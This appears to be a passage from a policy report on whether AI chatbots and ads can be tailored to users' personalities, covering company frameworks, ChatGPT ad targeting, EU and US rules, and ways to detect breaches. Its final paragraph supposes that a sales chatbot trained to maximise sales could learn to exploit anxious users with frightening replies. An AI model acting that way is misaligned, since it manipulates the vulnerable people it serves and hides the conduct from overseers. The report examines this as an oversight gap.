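Other companies have made different choices. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic, which develops Claude, left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy because it considered the capability too poorly understood. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

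AI companies' rules for their customers address personality tailoring more directly than these frameworks do. OpenAI places restrictions on using its tools to write individualised campaign messages, even if a human checks them, or to decide which voter gets which message. It also restricts profiling people by their personal traits. Anthropic kept its ban on voter and campaign targeting when it relaxed its other rules on political content in August 2025.

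But a persuader can do the profiling and the writing separately. Matz and colleagues asked for an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted" without mentioning a real person. If an advertiser does the same and matches the ad to customers elsewhere, the AI company sees only a copywriting job. An advertiser can also run a model with published weights on its own computers, where the developer can't see the requests.

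### Can conversations be used to choose ads?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026 and had launched them in five more countries, including the UK and Japan, by August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that ads appear below answers on the free and cheapest paid plans. The company promises that ads don't influence the answers, that advertisers never see conversations and that it doesn't accept political ads. But it uses the current conversation to choose an ad, along with past chats and memories if personalisation is on. Users can turn personalisation off, or avoid ads by accepting a lower message limit. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes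 how a language model helps select the ad by interpreting what the user wants over several turns of a conversation.

OpenAI doesn't mention personality scores, but ads could match personalities without them. If a firm submits one frightening ad and one calm ad, and the system learns from past conversations who tends to click on which, it may show the frightening one mostly to anxious people. Facebook's delivery system may have done the same in Matz and colleagues' experiments.

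Advertisers can also use profiles from elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes a test by 404 Media, which found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and aim ads at the ChatGPT users on them. OpenAI says that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target it, and that advertisers can't see who matched. This minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but advertisers could still target a personality type. A company with inferred extraversion scores for a million customers could upload the most extraverted tenth as one list and the most introverted tenth as another, then write an ad for each. The lists wouldn't show how the company had chosen the people on them.

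In Europe, OpenAI needs consent for personalised ads that draw on earlier chats, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung*. OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interest", another legal basis under the GDPR, for generic ads, which use the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device. It can therefore still match a generic ad to what someone has just written, such as a description of their money worries.

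Rules about where ads can appear matter more in such a case. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive content such as personal health, mental health and politics. But it changed the details four times between March and August 2026, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). In April it stopped blocking ads by default in chats that ask for financial or medical advice. The latest version of its *Ad policies* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 20 November, still has a category for sensitive conversations.

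Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the content and ads they see on its apps. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude and built an advertising campaign around it (Intelligibberish, *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy*, 2026). The promise removes one reason to profile Claude's users, but Anthropic could abandon it, and other businesses can still build sales chatbots with its models.

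### Who could detect a breach?

The table shows whether each main rule covers inferred trait scores, whether it covers tailoring in a private conversation, and who could notice a breach.

| Rule | Inferred trait scores | Private conversations | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if the persuasion is manipulative and harmful | Yes | Regulators with access to company records |
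| GDPR | Yes, but usually not as a special category | Yes | Regulators, and users who request their data |
| Digital Services Act | Only if they reveal a special category | Probably not, as it regulates platforms that publish users' content | Regulators and researchers with platform data |
| EU political advertising rules | Yes | Only if the conversation counts as a political ad | Regulators, researchers and journalists |
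| California privacy law | Yes | Yes | The state, and users who request their data |
| OpenAI's campaign rules | Yes | Yes, including campaign chatbots | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's advertising rules | Not mentioned | Only the ads, not the answers | OpenAI |

Targeting is best documented for political ads in Europe. Publishers and campaigns must keep records of it, and independent researchers and journalists can request information about it. The legal scholar van Drunen describes how researchers can combine these requests with public ad libraries. Private conversations have no such library, and someone who gets a tailored reply has no other version to compare it with.

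Researchers could test a chatbot from outside. They could create some accounts with anxious-sounding histories and others with calm ones, ask the same question from each, and count how many replies appeal to fear. If the true shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of conversations they need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

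Researchers would need about 3,800 conversations with each kind of account to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, and the company might block the accounts before they finished the study. A difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because a chatbot designed to be considerate should also answer anxious people differently. The researchers would have to judge whether the replies to anxious users were more frightening than the facts justified.

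Regulators can demand internal documents, which would expose a company that had instructed its chatbot to exploit anxious users. But a sales chatbot could also learn to do this without being instructed to, if its training rewarded whichever replies sold most. To detect this, regulators would have to examine which replies the training had rewarded, and for which customers.
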